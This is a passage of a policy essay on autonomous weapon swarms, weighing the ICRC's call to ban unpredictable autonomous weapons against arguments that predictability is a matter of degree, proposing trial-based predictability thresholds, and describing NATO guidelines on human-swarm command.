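Some states and humanitarian bodies reject the idea of an acceptable level of risk for certain weapons. Blanchard and colleagues quote a 2021 recommendation by the International Committee of the Red Cross to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The committee's main reason is that these weapons have indiscriminate effects. On this view, a low estimated failure rate does not make a weapon acceptable if the people who launch it cannot tell what it will attack.

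This argument clearly applies to swarms because emergent behaviour is hard to predict. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, an article by the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, asks whether Golden Horde weapons might adapt their plays in ways that operators did not anticipate, and how much control people would keep if the weapons could change targets based on their own sensor data. It says international talks should provide clear guidance on human control. The Air Force answered that people had set the targets, plays and rules in advance.

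Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, since no real weapon is completely predictable and no sensible military would use a completely unpredictable one. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if its actual impact were negligible. For example, a swarm's search pattern might vary unpredictably without affecting what the swarm attacks.

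The word "sufficiently" means that a prohibition would need a threshold too. One way to set it would be to measure how well planners can predict the swarm's attacks. Before each of 100 trials, planners could write down which targets the swarm will attack, where and by when, and observers could count how often they were right. Few people would call the swarm unpredictable if the planners were right 99 times, but if they were right only 70 times, a commander could hardly claim to have chosen what it attacked. The trials would have to include jamming and losses, since the swarm's behaviour is easiest to predict when nothing goes wrong.

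If a swarm fails the standard, a tolerance with waivers would still let a senior official accept the extra risk and use it, whereas a ban would forbid its use however urgent the need. Some governments favour a two-tier system that prohibits the least predictable weapons and regulates the rest. That seems compatible with numerical limits, which could apply to the swarms that remain legal.

### NATO's work on human-swarm interaction

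A NATO research group could take up part of this problem. Kohler reports that the group, led by the United States and Sweden, is drafting guidelines for the command, control, design and operation of swarms across the alliance. It focuses on the change from steering each vehicle to giving the swarm an objective that its software carries out. Major Richard Agbeyibor of the US Air Force Test Pilot School said that an operator cannot directly control every vehicle in a swarm of dozens or hundreds.

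Kohler's account of the work does not mention limits on risk. The group may be planning some, but its stated aims are about how people and swarms should work together. Those aims would be a good starting point for setting limits, because several useful ones concern the operator: how many vehicles one person may supervise, how quickly that person must be able to stop an attack, and how many munitions may still strike after the order to stop. NATO members could test all three in exercises, and agreed figures would help when one country's officer has to command another country's swarm.
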